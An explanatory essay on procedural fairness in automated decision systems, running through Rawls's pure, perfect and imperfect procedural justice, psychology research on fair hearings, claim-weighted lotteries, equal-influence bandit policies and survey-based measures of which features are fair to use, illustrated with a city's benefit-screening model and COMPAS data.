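# Procedural justice and algorithmic fairness: what makes an automated decision process fair

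## What procedural fairness means in automated decisions

Procedural fairness, which some researchers call process fairness, is the fairness of how someone reaches a decision, whatever they decide. Outcome fairness, which many papers call distributive fairness, concerns how decisions and mistakes are distributed among people. Law and philosophy have long distinguished the two, and the distinction now matters for automated decision systems. Such a system consists of software that makes or strongly shapes decisions about people, together with the institution that uses it. Banks use these systems for loan applications, US courts for bail and sentencing, and employers for evaluating job candidates.

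Most research on the fairness of these systems has looked at outcomes. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, criticizes the standard fairness measures for covering only a model's outputs and not the process behind them. The field's history partly explains this focus. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, the field grew quickly after the news site ProPublica reported in 2016 on COMPAS, a tool that predicts which US defendants will reoffend. ProPublica found that COMPAS mislabelled black defendants as future criminals almost twice as often as white ones. The debate that followed was about which statistic a fair tool should equalize, and it led many people to assume that fairness must involve a formula of that kind.

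Someone whose benefit claim has stalled may have a complaint that no such formula covers. Perhaps nobody told her why it stalled, the system counted something against her that it should not have, or nobody who lives on benefits had a say in its design. Complaints like these rest on a bolder idea, that under the right conditions a fair process makes its outcome fair. The philosopher John Rawls (1999) worked out this idea for whole societies in *A Theory of Justice*.

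### From past cases to a decision

Suppose a city receives more benefit applications than its staff can check, and buys a model to choose which ones to investigate. An investigation delays payment for weeks, which harms applicants who are eligible. The applicants are the decision subjects, the people the system makes decisions about.

Developers build the model from closed cases. Each case has features, single pieces of information about a person (declared income, household size, number of address changes), and a label, which records what the investigators concluded. *Do the Ends Justify the Means?* (Morse, Teodorescu and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual routine. Developers split the labelled cases into a training set and a test set. Software adjusts the model's parameters until its predictions fit the training set, and the developers then compare its predictions with the known labels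 in the test set.

The model can then score new applicants. It takes each application as a list of features and produces a score, say between 0 and 1. The city investigates everyone who scores above a threshold, such as 0.6. If the model is accurate, about seven in ten applicants with a score of 0.7 are ineligible, but the score doesn't identify which ones.

People make more of the choices in this process than the word "automated" suggests. Somebody at the city picks the threshold, and the labels record somebody's earlier judgement. In the mortgage example that Morse and colleagues use, the label is the bank's own past decision, so a model that closely fits those labels predicts what the bank would have done rather than who would have repaid. If the city's investigators used to treat one neighbourhood more harshly, the model will probably do the same.

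A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race or sex, on which the law or common morality restricts unequal treatment. Even if the city deletes this attribute from every file, the files may still contain a proxy, a feature that carries information about the attribute because the two are correlated. In a segregated city, for example, postcode is a proxy for race.

### Measuring the outcome

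Now give the city two groups of 100 applicants each. In group A, 40 are in fact ineligible; in group B, 20 are. A "positive" in this setting is a flag for investigation, which is bad news for the person who gets it. A true positive is an ineligible applicant whom the system flags, and a false positive is an eligible applicant whom it flags. Here is one possible result:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
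| Ineligible applicants | 40 | 20 |
| Flags among them (true positives) | 30 | 15 |
| Eligible applicants | 60 | 80 |
| Flags among them (false positives) | 6 | 8 |
| All flags | 36 | 23 |

The true positive rate is the share of ineligible applicants whom the system flags. It is 75% in both groups (30 of 40 in group A and 15 of 20 in group B). The false positive rate is the share of eligible applicants whom the system flags. It is 10% in both groups (6 of 60 and 8 of 80). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy instead divides false positives by the number of flags, which gives a different quantity from the usual false positive rate. Equalized odds requires both rates to match across groups, so this system satisfies it.

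The city's process flags 36% of group A and 23% of group B, so it fails demographic parity, which requires that groups receive the positive decision at equal rates. The city could meet this requirement by flagging 30 people in each group, but it generally can't satisfy every such fairness measure at once when the groups differ in how many members are ineligible.

The table does not show how the city chose those 59 people. A model or a group of clerks could have produced the same numbers. The 14 eligible applicants might have received a letter with reasons and a phone number, or they might have received no notice beyond a missing payment.

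### Rawls's three kinds of procedure

In a book first published in 1971, Rawls sorts procedures by whether there is a standard for the right result independent of the procedure and, if so, whether any procedure is sure to meet it.

Perfect procedural justice has an independent standard for a fair outcome and a procedure guaranteed to produce that outcome. For example, several people want to share a cake, and the fair division is an equal one. If one person cuts the cake and takes the last piece, he will make the slices equal, provided he can cut evenly and wants as much cake as he can get. Rawls thought perfect procedural justice was rare, if not impossible, in cases of much practical interest.

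In imperfect procedural justice, there is a standard for the right outcome, but no procedure can guarantee that outcome. Rawls's example is a criminal trial. The right result is a conviction if and only if the defendant committed the offence, and no rules of evidence will always deliver that. An innocent person can go to prison even though everyone in the courtroom behaved properly.

Unlike the other kinds, pure procedural justice has no separate standard for the right result. Any result is fair if people followed a fair procedure. In Rawls's gambling example, if people freely make a series of bets at fair odds and without cheating, the final distribution of cash is fair, "or at least not unfair", whoever holds the money. He adds two conditions that are easy to overlook. People must actually carry out the procedure, since almost any distribution of cash *could* have come from fair bets, and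 that possibility justifies nothing. The background must also be fair. Rawls was writing about how a whole society with just institutions distributes its advantages, so applying the idea to one benefits office stretches it.

According to *Procedural justice* (2015), an entry in *The Cambridge Rawls Lexicon*, the procedures in the cake and trial cases are just because their results are just, whereas in the pure case, such as a lottery, the result is just because the procedure is.

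The city's screening is like the trial in that an applicant's eligibility is a fact, and the model can get it wrong. But the city must also decide how many eligible people it is acceptable to investigate in order to catch one more ineligible one, and how the unavoidable mistakes should fall between group A and group B. There is no agreed answer to check these decisions against, which makes pure procedural justice tempting.

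Machine learning researchers have drawn on different kinds of procedural justice. *Group Fairness Is Not Derivable From Justice* (2022) uses the perfect and imperfect kinds to analyse a measure close to equalized odds, and explicitly sets aside the pure kind. *Procedural Fairness Through Decoupling Objectionable Data Generating Components* (2023) is inspired by the pure kind, so it places its requirements on the data-generating process and sets no separate test for the predictions.

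### The psychology of a fair hearing

The other source of the idea is experimental. In the 1970s the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker studied which procedures people find fair. This is perceived fairness, a different subject from Rawls's. According to Tom Tyler's *What Is Procedural Justice?* (1988), Thibaut and Walker proposed that litigants' satisfaction with a ruling depends partly on how fair they think the process was, independently of other influences, and their own data and later studies supported this.

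Thibaut and Walker distinguished two kinds of control that a person in a dispute might have, process control over the opportunity to present evidence and decision control over the final decision. An applicant who can send the city a missing payslip before it scores her has some process control. In *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness*, Lee, Jain and colleagues (2019) adapt decision control to automated systems as "outcome control", the power to appeal or change a result after the algorithm produces it.

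Lee and colleagues summarize the theory as the claim that more control over either the process or the decision makes results seem fairer, but the early work was more specific. In *Procedure* (1976), LaTour, Houlden and colleagues, including Thibaut and Walker, predicted from earlier experiments that people would prefer procedures in which the disputants control the evidence and a third party controls the decision. Tyler's review of later studies likewise found that process control mattered more than decision control, or was the only one that mattered. The classic findings therefore support giving people a hearing more strongly than giving them a veto.

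LaTour and colleagues summarize an experiment in which some participants knew that the evidence in a dispute favoured them, some knew that it hurt them, and some did not know which side they would be on, a condition the researchers took from Rawls. Preferences for procedures were similar overall, but people with the evidence on their side leaned more towards procedures that left control with the judge, and those with it against them leaned away from such procedures. Participants who didn't know their position preferred, and judged fair, procedures that they believed helped the weaker party while giving both sides a way to be heard.

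How much a hearing matters may also depend on the dispute. In 1978 Thibaut and Walker argued that inquiries led by officials suit disputes about scientific truth, while all legal cases call for adversarial procedures, in which the parties control the evidence. Sevier (2020), in *A [Relational] Theory of Procedure*, tested this in three experiments and found that the public does not see all legal cases alike. They treat a "whodunit" as mainly a question of truth, and his results suggest that they accept a tribunal more readily when its procedure suits the kind of dispute. Checking a benefit claim is mostly a factual matter, so people might find an inquiry led by officials fairer there than in sentencing, though this is an extrapolation from courts.

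The psychologist Gerald Leventhal supplied a longer list in 1980. His six rules, with what each would ask of the city:

- Consistency: the same model and the same threshold for everyone, this month and next.
- Bias suppression: no official can wave a friend's application through.
- Accuracy: the income figures are current and belong to the right person.
- Correctability: an applicant can get a mistaken flag removed.
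- Representation: the concerns of claimants count at every stage, including the choice of features.
- Ethicality: the city does not trawl private messages for inconsistencies.

Leventhal's rules are less purely procedural than they look. Tyler defines accuracy as the ability to reach solutions of objectively high quality, and consistency as similar treatment and outcomes. Morse and colleagues define accuracy more narrowly, as the use of valid, high-quality information. On Tyler's reading, someone who applies the rules is also judging results.

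Morse and colleagues also assess five popular statistical criteria, including demographic parity and equalized odds, against the six rules. They rate all five high on consistency and low on correctability. These ratings are the researchers' own judgements, not measurements, but the low scores for correctability are hard to dispute, because equalizing error rates does not give anyone a way to appeal a decision.

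Tyler interviewed 652 Chicago residents about their recent dealings with the police and courts, and found that seven considerations contributed independently to whether they thought the authorities had acted fairly. Several match Leventhal's rules, but the list also includes how hard the authorities were trying to be fair and how honest they were. It is not obvious what in a scoring model would correspond to either of these.

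Whether people accept a decision is a separate question from whether it is just, since they can accept an unjust result because the officials were polite, or resent a just one. Writers on algorithms often blur this distinction by moving between this research on acceptance and Rawls's theory of justice. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, for example, reports that people accept unfavourable decisions more willingly when they believe the process was fair, and then presents pure procedural justice as the philosophical statement of that point.

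### Three things "the process" can mean

A second and probably more damaging confusion is over what "the process" means in an automated decision. It can mean the rule the model applies, how the person is treated, or how people developed the system.

Computer scientists tend to use "procedural fairness" to mean the fairness of the decision rule. *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning* (2024) starts from a 2018 definition under which a model's process fairness is the share of users who think it fair to use every one of its features. The paper objects that a model can use a sensitive feature without deciding unfairly, and proposes checking whether the model's decision logic is consistent across individuals and groups. Both definitions assess only the model, so they don't cover how people are treated outside it, such as whether a city using the model answers its phone.

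In work that follows Thibaut and Walker, procedural fairness concerns how the person is treated. The central idea is voice, the chance for the person to state her case before or after a decision. *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023) warns that an explanation may do little for voice if the person has no way to contest the decision. For example, a flagged applicant might receive a clear explanation of her score but no address to reply to.

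Development is the stage before anyone applies. It raises the questions of who set the system's aims, who chose the data, and whether affected people took part, which researchers call participation. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) classifies these questions as "structure", separate from procedure. Its example is a hiring tool that recommends candidates from each group in matching proportions, but applicants cannot correct a result and people with disabilities have no part in building the tool.

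These categories overlap. *Artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy, and the rule of law* (2021), a primer, distinguishes "design fairness" from "subject fairness", but its design fairness includes the choice of features and even whether different groups get similar outcomes. The city's threshold of 0.6 shows why the overlap is hard to avoid. The threshold is part of the rule, somebody chose it during development, with or without asking claimants, and whether the city tells an applicant about it is part of how the city treats her.

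Much of the disagreement about procedural fairness comes from confusing these three meanings. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) reports a complaint by the legal scholar Alice Xiang and the computer scientist Deborah Raji that machine learning researchers use the term too narrowly from a legal point of view, and should examine the system around the algorithm and its use. In the city, the supplier may call the process fair because the model never sees nationality, while an applicant calls it unfair because nobody read her letter, and both can be right. Distinguishing the meanings won't end the argument, because people still disagree about which matters most and whether any of them could justify flagging 36 people in one group and 23 in the other.

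## The view that a fair procedure makes its outcome fair

If a fair procedure could justify flagging 36 people in one group and 23 in the other, the city would only have to show that its procedure was fair. Rawls's pure procedural justice is the obvious philosophical support for this defence, but its conditions would be hard to meet for many automated decision systems.

### Rawls's argument

Rawls sees society as a cooperative venture governed by public rules. The rules set out what people will be entitled to if they do certain things, and people plan their lives accordingly. For example, someone might train as a nurse partly because of what nurses earn. By the time there is anything to distribute, people already have claims on it, and a just distribution is whatever results from honouring those claims under just rules.

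This is why Rawls thinks there is no separate test of the outcome. Suppose someone describes a stock of goods and the known desires of a set of people, then asks which division is best. Rawls replies that "there is simply no answer to this question", because the description leaves out what people did and what the rules had led them to expect.

He contrasts this with what he calls allocative justice, where a fixed collection of goods is divided among particular people who did not produce it and have no prior claims on it. In that case he finds it natural to divide the goods by need, or even to maximize total satisfaction. Utilitarians judge every distribution by the satisfaction it produces, so they always have a test of the outcome that is separate from the procedure. For them, social institutions are therefore a case of imperfect procedural justice.

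That contrast is a problem for applying pure procedural justice to automated decisions, because many of these decisions look allocative. Patients on a waiting list, for example, did not produce the donated kidneys. The city's benefits are a mixed case, because applicants have claims under public rules, but the city must also decide how to allocate a fixed amount of investigators' time.

People must actually carry out the procedure because there is no separate test of whether its outcome is fair. A badly run trial can still convict the right person, and new evidence might later confirm it. Without such a check, a distribution can be fair or unfair only because of how it came about. A thief can't justify keeping a wallet by arguing that its owner might have lost the money at cards. For the same reason, the city's supplier can't defend a list of flagged applicants by showing that a fair process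 might have produced it.

The history must also include the fair background. For the distribution of a society's advantages, Rawls requires a just constitution and just economic and social institutions, which officials administer impartially. He writes that without fair equality of opportunity, the principle that positions must be open to everyone on fair terms, distributive justice "could not be left to take care of itself". Even when these conditions are met, he says only that the outcome is just so long as it falls "within a certain range", so he does not exempt outcomes from inspection altogether.

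A society that meets these conditions no longer has to keep track of everyone's changing position. Rawls thinks it is a mistake to demand that every transaction be just when viewed in isolation. Not having to judge each decision separately would help an office that makes thousands of them a week, but Rawls allows this only where the background conditions are just.

### Lotteries among people with claims

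A lottery is the simplest pure procedure, since nobody can say in advance who ought to win. In *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) argue that institutions using machine learning to hand out scarce goods should often leave part of the choice to chance. They rely on the philosopher John Broome rather than Rawls.

In Broome's theory, a person has a claim to a good when others owe it to her as a matter of fairness, whether because she needs, deserves or has earned it. Claims differ from rights, which settle what must happen, and from benefits in a utilitarian calculation, which no longer count once the total is known. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, the loser's claim remains after the surgeon picks the other patient. A fair draw gives the loser what Broome calls "surrogate satisfaction", a real chance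 in place of the kidney. For unequal claims, he proposes a lottery with odds that reflect the strength of each claim, because if equal claims call for equal chances, it would be strange for a slightly weaker claim to earn no chance at all.

Jain and colleagues turn this into a definition. Each person has a claim between 0 and 1, and the institution draws one winner per round until the goods run out. The draw is fair in Broome's sense if, in every round, people with stronger claims have a higher chance than people with weaker ones, and everyone with a claim above zero has some chance. One way to satisfy both conditions is to set each person's chance to their claim divided by the sum of the claims still in the draw. With a single training place and claims of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the chances are 60%, 30% and 10%. The usual practice of ranking people and giving the goods to those at the top fails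 because everyone else has a chance of zero. A lottery with equal odds also fails whenever the claims differ.

Jain and colleagues have another argument for lotteries that doesn't depend on Broome. Several institutions may rank people in the same way, and the paper cites a figure that over 60% of Fortune 100 companies use the same hiring vendor. If three employers can each interview a quarter of the same pool of equally good applicants, and all three use one ranking, 75% of the applicants get no interview. If each employer instead holds its own lottery for the same number of interviews, the share falls to about 42% (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75).

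The philosopher Brad Hooker objected to Broome that weighted lotteries can give very bad results when claims are very unequal. In Jain and colleagues' version, one patient has a 99% chance of surviving with the kidney and another has a 1% chance. A weighted lottery would sometimes give the kidney to the second patient, which Hooker would call a great unfairness. Jain and colleagues accept the objection and propose a partial lottery, in which people with the strongest claims are selected outright and only those near the cut-off enter the draw.

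They tried this on Swiss data from 2003 about 78,294 unemployed people who had received no assistance. They wanted to predict who would stay out of work for at least a year, as 44% did, and offer help to a quarter of the people. When help went to those with the highest predictions, it reached the right people 63.3% of the time, on average across three types of model. The researchers then gave half the places to the people with the highest predictions and drew lots for the other half among people on either side of the cut-off. Accuracy fell by 0.8 percentage points. In another version, they retrained the model 11 times on random halves of the training data, gave places to everyone whom all 11 models ranked in the top quarter, and drew lots for the remaining places among people whom at least one model had ranked there. With one type of model, this randomized 32% of the places and lowered accuracy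 by 0.2 points.

These losses are small largely because the ranking was poor. More than a third of the people it picked would have found work within the year anyway, and the model could barely distinguish those just above the cut-off from those just below it. This supports Jain and colleagues' claim that a strict ranking implies more knowledge than the institution has. If the model were much more accurate, the losses from a lottery would be larger, and the case for it would depend more heavily on Broome's argument.

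The lottery is also not purely procedural. If the odds are right, whoever wins has won fairly. But the odds depend on the strength of people's claims, which an institution can misjudge, so the lottery is a pure procedure within an imperfect one. Jain and colleagues do share Rawls's insistence on an actual procedure. They don't accept the inconsistency of human judges as a substitute for a lottery, because prejudice tends to concentrate the bad luck on the same groups.

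They do not want lotteries everywhere. A criminal court must decide each case on its own facts, not by comparing defendants, so randomizing verdicts would be unfair. The city's screening falls in between. An applicant's eligibility depends only on facts about her, but if the city can investigate only 59 people, it could reasonably draw lots among those who score close to 0.6.

### Equal shares in a decision

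A lottery gives each person a chance at the good. In *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits*, Caiata, Blair and Larson (2026) instead give each person an equal share of influence over a choice that affects the whole group, and they cite pure procedural justice as their inspiration. In a bandit problem, a system chooses repeatedly among several options and learns from the results which ones give the highest average reward. In the multi-agent version, every choice produces a reward for each member of the group, and an option that suits one member may not suit another. The system's policy is the set of probabilities with which it chooses each option.

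The researchers explain their idea with an example of two children and three car seats. Both children like the front seat best, then the back right, then the back left. If one child always sits in the back right while the other alternates between the front and the back left, the two could score equally on a measure of average satisfaction, even though the first child never gets the front seat. The researchers think a good second choice doesn't make up for never getting the first.

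Their definition supposes that there are *N* people and that the policy gives option *k* the probability *pₖ*. The policy is procedurally fair if it is possible to find numbers *yᵢₖ*, none of them negative, for how much of that probability each person *i* contributes, such that:

- everyone contributes the same total: Σₖ *yᵢₖ* = 1/*N* for every person *i*;
- people contribute only to their favourites: *yᵢₖ* = 0 unless option *k* has the highest average reward for person *i* (someone with tied favourites may split her share between them);
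- the contributions add up to the policy: *pₖ* = Σᵢ *yᵢₖ* for every option *k*.

A policy that falls short gets a score between 0 and 1, which is the largest total contribution that respects these limits.

Suppose that a system chooses dinner every evening for three flatmates. Two of them like curry and the third likes pasta, and each gets a reward of 1 from the favourite and 0 from the other dish. Each flatmate controls a third of the probability, so the procedurally fair policy serves curry two-thirds of the time. Caiata and colleagues compare this policy with one that makes expected rewards as equal as possible and one that maximizes their sum:

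| Policy | Chance of curry | Expected reward, each curry lover | Expected reward, pasta lover | Total | Procedural score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal influence | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 5/3 | 1 |
| Equal rewards | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/2 | 5/6 |
| Highest total | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2/3 |

Under the equal-rewards policy, the curry lovers together hold two-thirds of the influence, but curry has only half of the probability. The score is 5/6 because of this one-sixth shortfall.

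Suppose the pasta lover gets only 0.5 from pasta, while the other two still get 1 from curry. Equal influence still means curry two-thirds of the time. Equal rewards now require pasta two-thirds of the time, which gives everybody an average of 1/3, and the highest total requires curry every night. Caiata and colleagues prove that in a group of any size with one dissenter whose reward lies strictly between 0 and 1, no policy can combine equal influence with either the most equal rewards or the highest total. They call the aims "fundamentally incompatible", which is too strong, since the proofs show only that the aims conflict in some groups. When everyone has the same single favourite, for example, equal influence and the highest total lead to the same policy.

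Another example in the paper seems to weaken the case for its definition. One person gets a reward of 1 from the first option and 0.99 from the second, and the other gets 0 and 1. A standard compromise rule, which maximizes the product of the two expected rewards, always picks the second option. Caiata and colleagues object that the first person never gets her favourite. Their policy would alternate evenly between the options, which raises her average reward from 0.99 to 0.995 but cuts the other person's from 1 to 0.5. They accept such losses because they consider representation valuable in itself. But the first person might gladly give up her say here for a say in something she cares about more, and the definition doesn't allow for that trade.

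Caiata and colleagues generated 7,776 artificial groups, each with 2 to 10 people and 2 to 10 options. The procedurally fair policy averaged 0.98 on their equality measure and 0.97 of the highest possible total reward. The five other policies averaged between 0.67 and 0.87 on the procedural score. In a test using real rankings of four candidates by 50 people, the procedurally fair policy scored 0.99 on equality and 0.90 on total reward. The policy with the highest total reward had a procedural score of only 0.38.

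The researchers conclude that their policy best balances the three aims, but this is less impressive than it sounds because their policy maximizes one of the three measures. The equality measure also differs little between policies in the artificial groups, where even the policy that ignores equality averaged 0.97. The experiments do provide fairly good evidence that equal influence often reduces total reward only slightly, and that a system designed for good outcomes usually won't provide equal influence unless it is designed to.

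A more basic problem is that the definition doesn't meet Rawls's requirement that the procedure actually be carried out. A policy counts as fair if its probabilities *can* be divided into equal shares, however the designer arrived at them. The flatmates need not vote or even know that the system exists, since it can infer their favourites from their rewards. The system does carry out the random draw, so that part of the procedure is real, but the paper's "equal voice" is a property of the probabilities.

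### Whether the theory fits a single decision

Some critics think Rawls is the wrong source for an account of algorithmic fairness. The Prindle Institute (2026), an ethics centre, points out that his conception of fairness explicitly concerns the basic structure of society, meaning its constitution, courts, property rules, economy and family. Rawls writes that the principles for this structure are "the object of the original agreement". Michelson (2023), in *Developing a Philosophical Framework for Fair Machine Learning*, argues that predicting reoffending raises much more specific injustices, against particular communities, and that it is an open question whether principles for whole societies can justify fairness measures for such tasks.

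The objection is strongest against researchers who apply Rawls's principles to one system at a time. His difference principle, for example, permits social and economic inequalities only if they bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged. *If the Difference Principle Won't Make a Real Difference in Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) argues that applying it locally is not enough to make a society fair. A bank could do its best for its worst-off borrowers without helping the worst-off people in the country, who may never apply for a loan.

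The idea of pure procedural justice is less vulnerable to this objection, because Rawls illustrates it with a few people gambling, so it can apply on a small scale, provided the background is just. Some automated systems are also close to the basic structure. A national benefits system or a court's risk tool is surely closer to it than a film recommender. But this reply makes the background condition harder to avoid, and Michelson notes that Rawls offered an ideal theory, not one designed for regulating present-day conditions.

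The original position, Rawls's thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their own place in society, is also hard to apply to the city's threshold for investigations. It isn't clear who should take part, since taxpayers and future claimants have a stake as well as current applicants. Rawls's parties are very cautious because their choice is permanent and the stakes are enormous, but the city can change its threshold next month. The least advantaged may be the eligible applicants whom the city wrongly investigates. They would be better off with no screening at all, so a principle that protects them would forbid even a very accurate system, which seems absurd. Rawls's parties also don't know the relevant probabilities, so they couldn't distinguish a threshold that wrongly flags 14 people from one that wrongly flags 140.

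People could still use the thought experiment for broad and lasting rules, such as a national law on automated decisions. For detailed choices they could instead use a version from the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, in which the parties know the probabilities but not their own future position. Both versions can help the city find a defensible rule, but because the choice is imaginary, neither can make the outcome fair in the way that a real lottery does.

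### Which cases are alike

The hardest objection for automated systems concerns background injustice. Philosophers widely accept that procedural justice requires treating like cases alike. In *Proceed with Caution*, Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach (2021) argue that in an unjust society an algorithm can't meet even this requirement on its own.

Their example is a US mortgage lender with an accurate model of who will default. The model gives the same result for people with the same credit risk, whatever their race or sex. Applicant A is a single mother whose career has gaps because she could not find affordable childcare. B and C are a couple in a neighbourhood that lenders once refused to serve because of its residents' race, and that still has underfunded schools and a polluting highway. D has no comparable disadvantage. All four are in fact high risks, so the lender will probably reject them,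 and by the standard of credit risk it has treated like cases alike.

Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach deny that the cases are alike. Injustice helped cause the credit risk of A, B and C, and it also shaped the features the model uses to predict that risk, such as their postcode. In statistical terms, this makes injustice a confounder. The model contains no information about it, but its predictions stay accurate for as long as the injustice persists, so better accuracy won't solve the problem. Whether D's case is relevantly like A's is a moral question, and the lender answered it, perhaps without noticing, by making credit risk the only thing that counts.

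Deleting race and sex from the data doesn't help, partly because proxies remain. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach mention that even a neighbourhood's average temperature can be a proxy for race, since districts that suffered racist lending now have more heat-radiating pavement and fewer trees. Deletion also hides how far injustice has shaped the scores. More elaborate statistical measures still require somebody to decide which people are comparable. If a lender rejects similar applications from Ana, a Black woman, and Betty, a white woman, Ana's rejection may do more damage because it combines with other decisions against her elsewhere. A measure that compares only the lender's decisions won't capture this difference.

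Their own proposal, "Wide Procedural Justice", treats the procedure as the whole sequence from the model to the human response. It requires people to judge similarity in light of structural injustice, and not to form a belief about how to treat someone from a score alone. A loan officer should ask whether there are options besides approval and refusal, how much a refusal would hurt this applicant, and whether her biases are affecting her judgement. If she is reasonably sure that injustice explains one applicant's risk but not another's, the first should get a more lenient rate. If she is unsure, she should suspend judgement, look for more information and meanwhile give the applicant the benefit of the doubt.

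One objection is that injustice is so widespread that lenders would never finish deliberating. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach reply that repeating an injustice on a massive scale is much worse than being slow. A lender can also act while it suspends judgement, by approving more loans to disadvantaged groups or treating its refusals as easy to revise.

The diagnosis is more convincing than the remedy. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach assume that decision-makers' biases are more likely to match the existing injustice than to oppose it, and use this as a reason not to jump to conclusions. But a biased loan officer who takes her time is still biased, and the proposal gives her more discretion. A lenient rate also may not help a borrower who defaults anyway and loses her home. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach also say that only humans can do the necessary deliberation. That claim was easier to defend in 2021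 than it is now, though their argument needs only the weaker claim that a credit score can't do it.

They also give up the idea that a fair procedure is enough to make its outcome fair. In a footnote they accept that a fair coin toss makes its result fair, but they don't think algorithmic decisions generally work this way, because the fairness of these procedures often depends on whether their outcomes meet independent standards, such as reducing structural injustice. They would even let a lender depart from treating like cases alike when justice in the outcome clearly demands it, which makes the lender's procedure, in Rawls's terms, closer to a trial than to a lottery.

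## The view that a fair process uses only acceptable features

Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach ask a lot of a lender. A simpler demand is that the lender keep certain facts about people out of its model, and many everyday complaints about automated decisions are about the use of such facts. For example, an applicant may object that the city counted her address changes against her, even if its system makes no more mistakes in her group than in any other.

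On this view, a process is fair if it uses only information that is acceptable to use, but it is hard to say which information qualifies. The law lists a few protected attributes, but address changes aren't among them. Nina Grgić-Hlača, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems in Germany, and her colleagues proposed asking people which information they consider acceptable.

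### Counting the people who accept every feature

Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues (2016), in *The Case for Process Fairness in Learning*, start from the individual. A person considers a model's process fair only if she thinks it fair to use every one of the model's features. The model's process fairness is the share of people who think so:

process fairness = |*U₁* ∩ *U₂* ∩ … ∩ *Uₖ*| ÷ |*U*|

Here *U* is the set of survey participants, *k* is the number of features in the model, and *Uᵢ* is the set of people who think feature *i* is fair to use. The symbol ∩ means the set of people who belong to every *Uᵢ*, and the bars mean the number of people in a set.

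Suppose the city asks five residents about three features:

| Resident | Declared income | Address changes | Household size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fair | fair | fair |
| 2 | fair | fair | unfair |
| 3 | fair | fair | unfair |
| 4 | fair | unfair | fair |
| 5 | fair | unfair | fair |

A model that uses only declared income scores 1. Three of the five residents accept address changes and three accept household size, so a model that uses either one alone scores 0.6. But a model that uses both scores only 0.2, because only resident 1 accepts both. If the city held a separate vote on each feature, all three would win, and the city would build a model that four of the five residents consider unfair.

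Adding a feature can never raise the score, since it can't increase the number of people who accept the whole set. A model with no features, which makes the same prediction for everyone, scores a perfect 1. The score also doesn't reflect how many objections each person has or how strongly they feel. Once household size is in the model, the city could add another feature that only residents 2 and 3 reject without changing the score.

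People may change their minds about a feature when they learn what it does, so the researchers added two variants. If feature *i* makes the predictions more accurate, feature-accuracy fairness replaces *Uᵢ* with the people who would accept the feature for that reason. If feature *i* widens the gap in results between groups, feature-disparity fairness replaces *Uᵢ* with the people who would accept the feature anyway.

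Suppose household size makes the city's model more accurate, and resident 2 would accept it for that reason. Residents 1 and 2 now accept all three features, so the feature-accuracy score is 0.4. Or suppose that counting address changes widens the gap between group A and group B, and residents 1 and 2 stop accepting that feature when they find out. Only resident 3 still accepts address changes, and she rejects household size, so the feature-disparity score is 0.

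Both variants need a test of what a feature does. The 2016 paper compares the model with and without the feature. *Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues, 2018), the fuller version of the proposal, instead adds the feature to an empty model and ignores small effects. The two tests can give different results. For example, if two features carry almost the same information, each helps on its own, but removing either from the finished model changes little. The researchers report that other reasonable choices gave similar results on their data.

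The proposal is one of the few numerical measures of process fairness. *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations* (Bian and You, 2025) lists 20 fairness measures, of which 16 concern outcomes. Three of the other four are the basic score and its two variants. All three depend only on which features go into the model, and critics object that assessing the inputs is not the same as assessing the process.

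### The price in accuracy

Dropping features usually makes predictions worse, so the researchers turned the choice of features into a search. They set a limit *t* on unfairness, which is 1 minus the fairness score, and looked for the feature set *S* that gives the most accurate model within that limit:

maximize accuracy(*S*), subject to unfairness(*S*) ≤ *t*

Nine features give 2⁹ = 512 possible sets, few enough to train a model on each, but 30 features give more than a billion. The researchers used a fast approximate method for the larger problem. It relies on diminishing returns: a new feature tends to add less accuracy when the model already has many, and fewer new objectors, because some people who dislike the feature have already rejected the model. Where the researchers could compare the method with a full search, its answers were close to the best possible.

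The 2018 study tried this on two US datasets, with 200 crowd workers (people who do small paid tasks online) for each. One dataset covers defendants in Broward County, Florida, whom officials screened with COMPAS in 2013 and 2014. The task is to predict from nine features who will reoffend. The other covers stops by New York police in 2011 under the stop-and-frisk programme, in which officers stopped and questioned people they suspected of a crime. The task is to predict from 30 features who is carrying an illegal weapon. For each feature, workers said whether it was fair to use, whether it was fair if it made predictions more accurate, and whether it was fair if it made one group more likely than another to be falsely predicted high-risk.

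The 2018 paper shows the answers only in charts, but the 2016 paper gives figures from an earlier survey of 100 workers on the same nine COMPAS features. The third question in that survey was about a feature that makes black people more likely than white people to get a high-risk assessment.

| Feature | Fair if it improves accuracy | Fair, with no information about its effect | Fair if it increases racial disparity |
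|---|---|---|---|
| Number of prior offences | 93% | 95% | 83% |
| Description of the charge | 92% | 86% | 71% |
| Degree of the charge | 91% | 85% | 69% |
| Juvenile felonies | 80% | 74% | 61% |
| Juvenile misdemeanours | 71% | 65% | 53% |
| Other juvenile offences | 69% | 63% | 52% |
| Age | 61% | 44% | 32% |
| Gender | 55% | 26% | 24% |
| Race | 42% | 21% | 17% |

The 2018 survey found the same broad pattern. Workers were most comfortable with using facts about the current case and the adult record, less so with the juvenile record, and least with age, sex and race. In the stop-and-frisk data, they thought suspicion of a violent crime was fairer to use than "acting furtively", which they thought was fairer than sex or race.

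Grgić-Hlača and colleagues then trained all 512 COMPAS models. As they relaxed the limit on unfairness, the search first added the number of prior offences, and accuracy rose sharply. Details of the charge raised it slightly further. When the limit reached 0.55, the search dropped features it had previously selected and added age, and accuracy jumped again. Accuracy then levelled off because the remaining features, including race and sex, added little. On these data, excluding race therefore reduces accuracy much less than excluding age.

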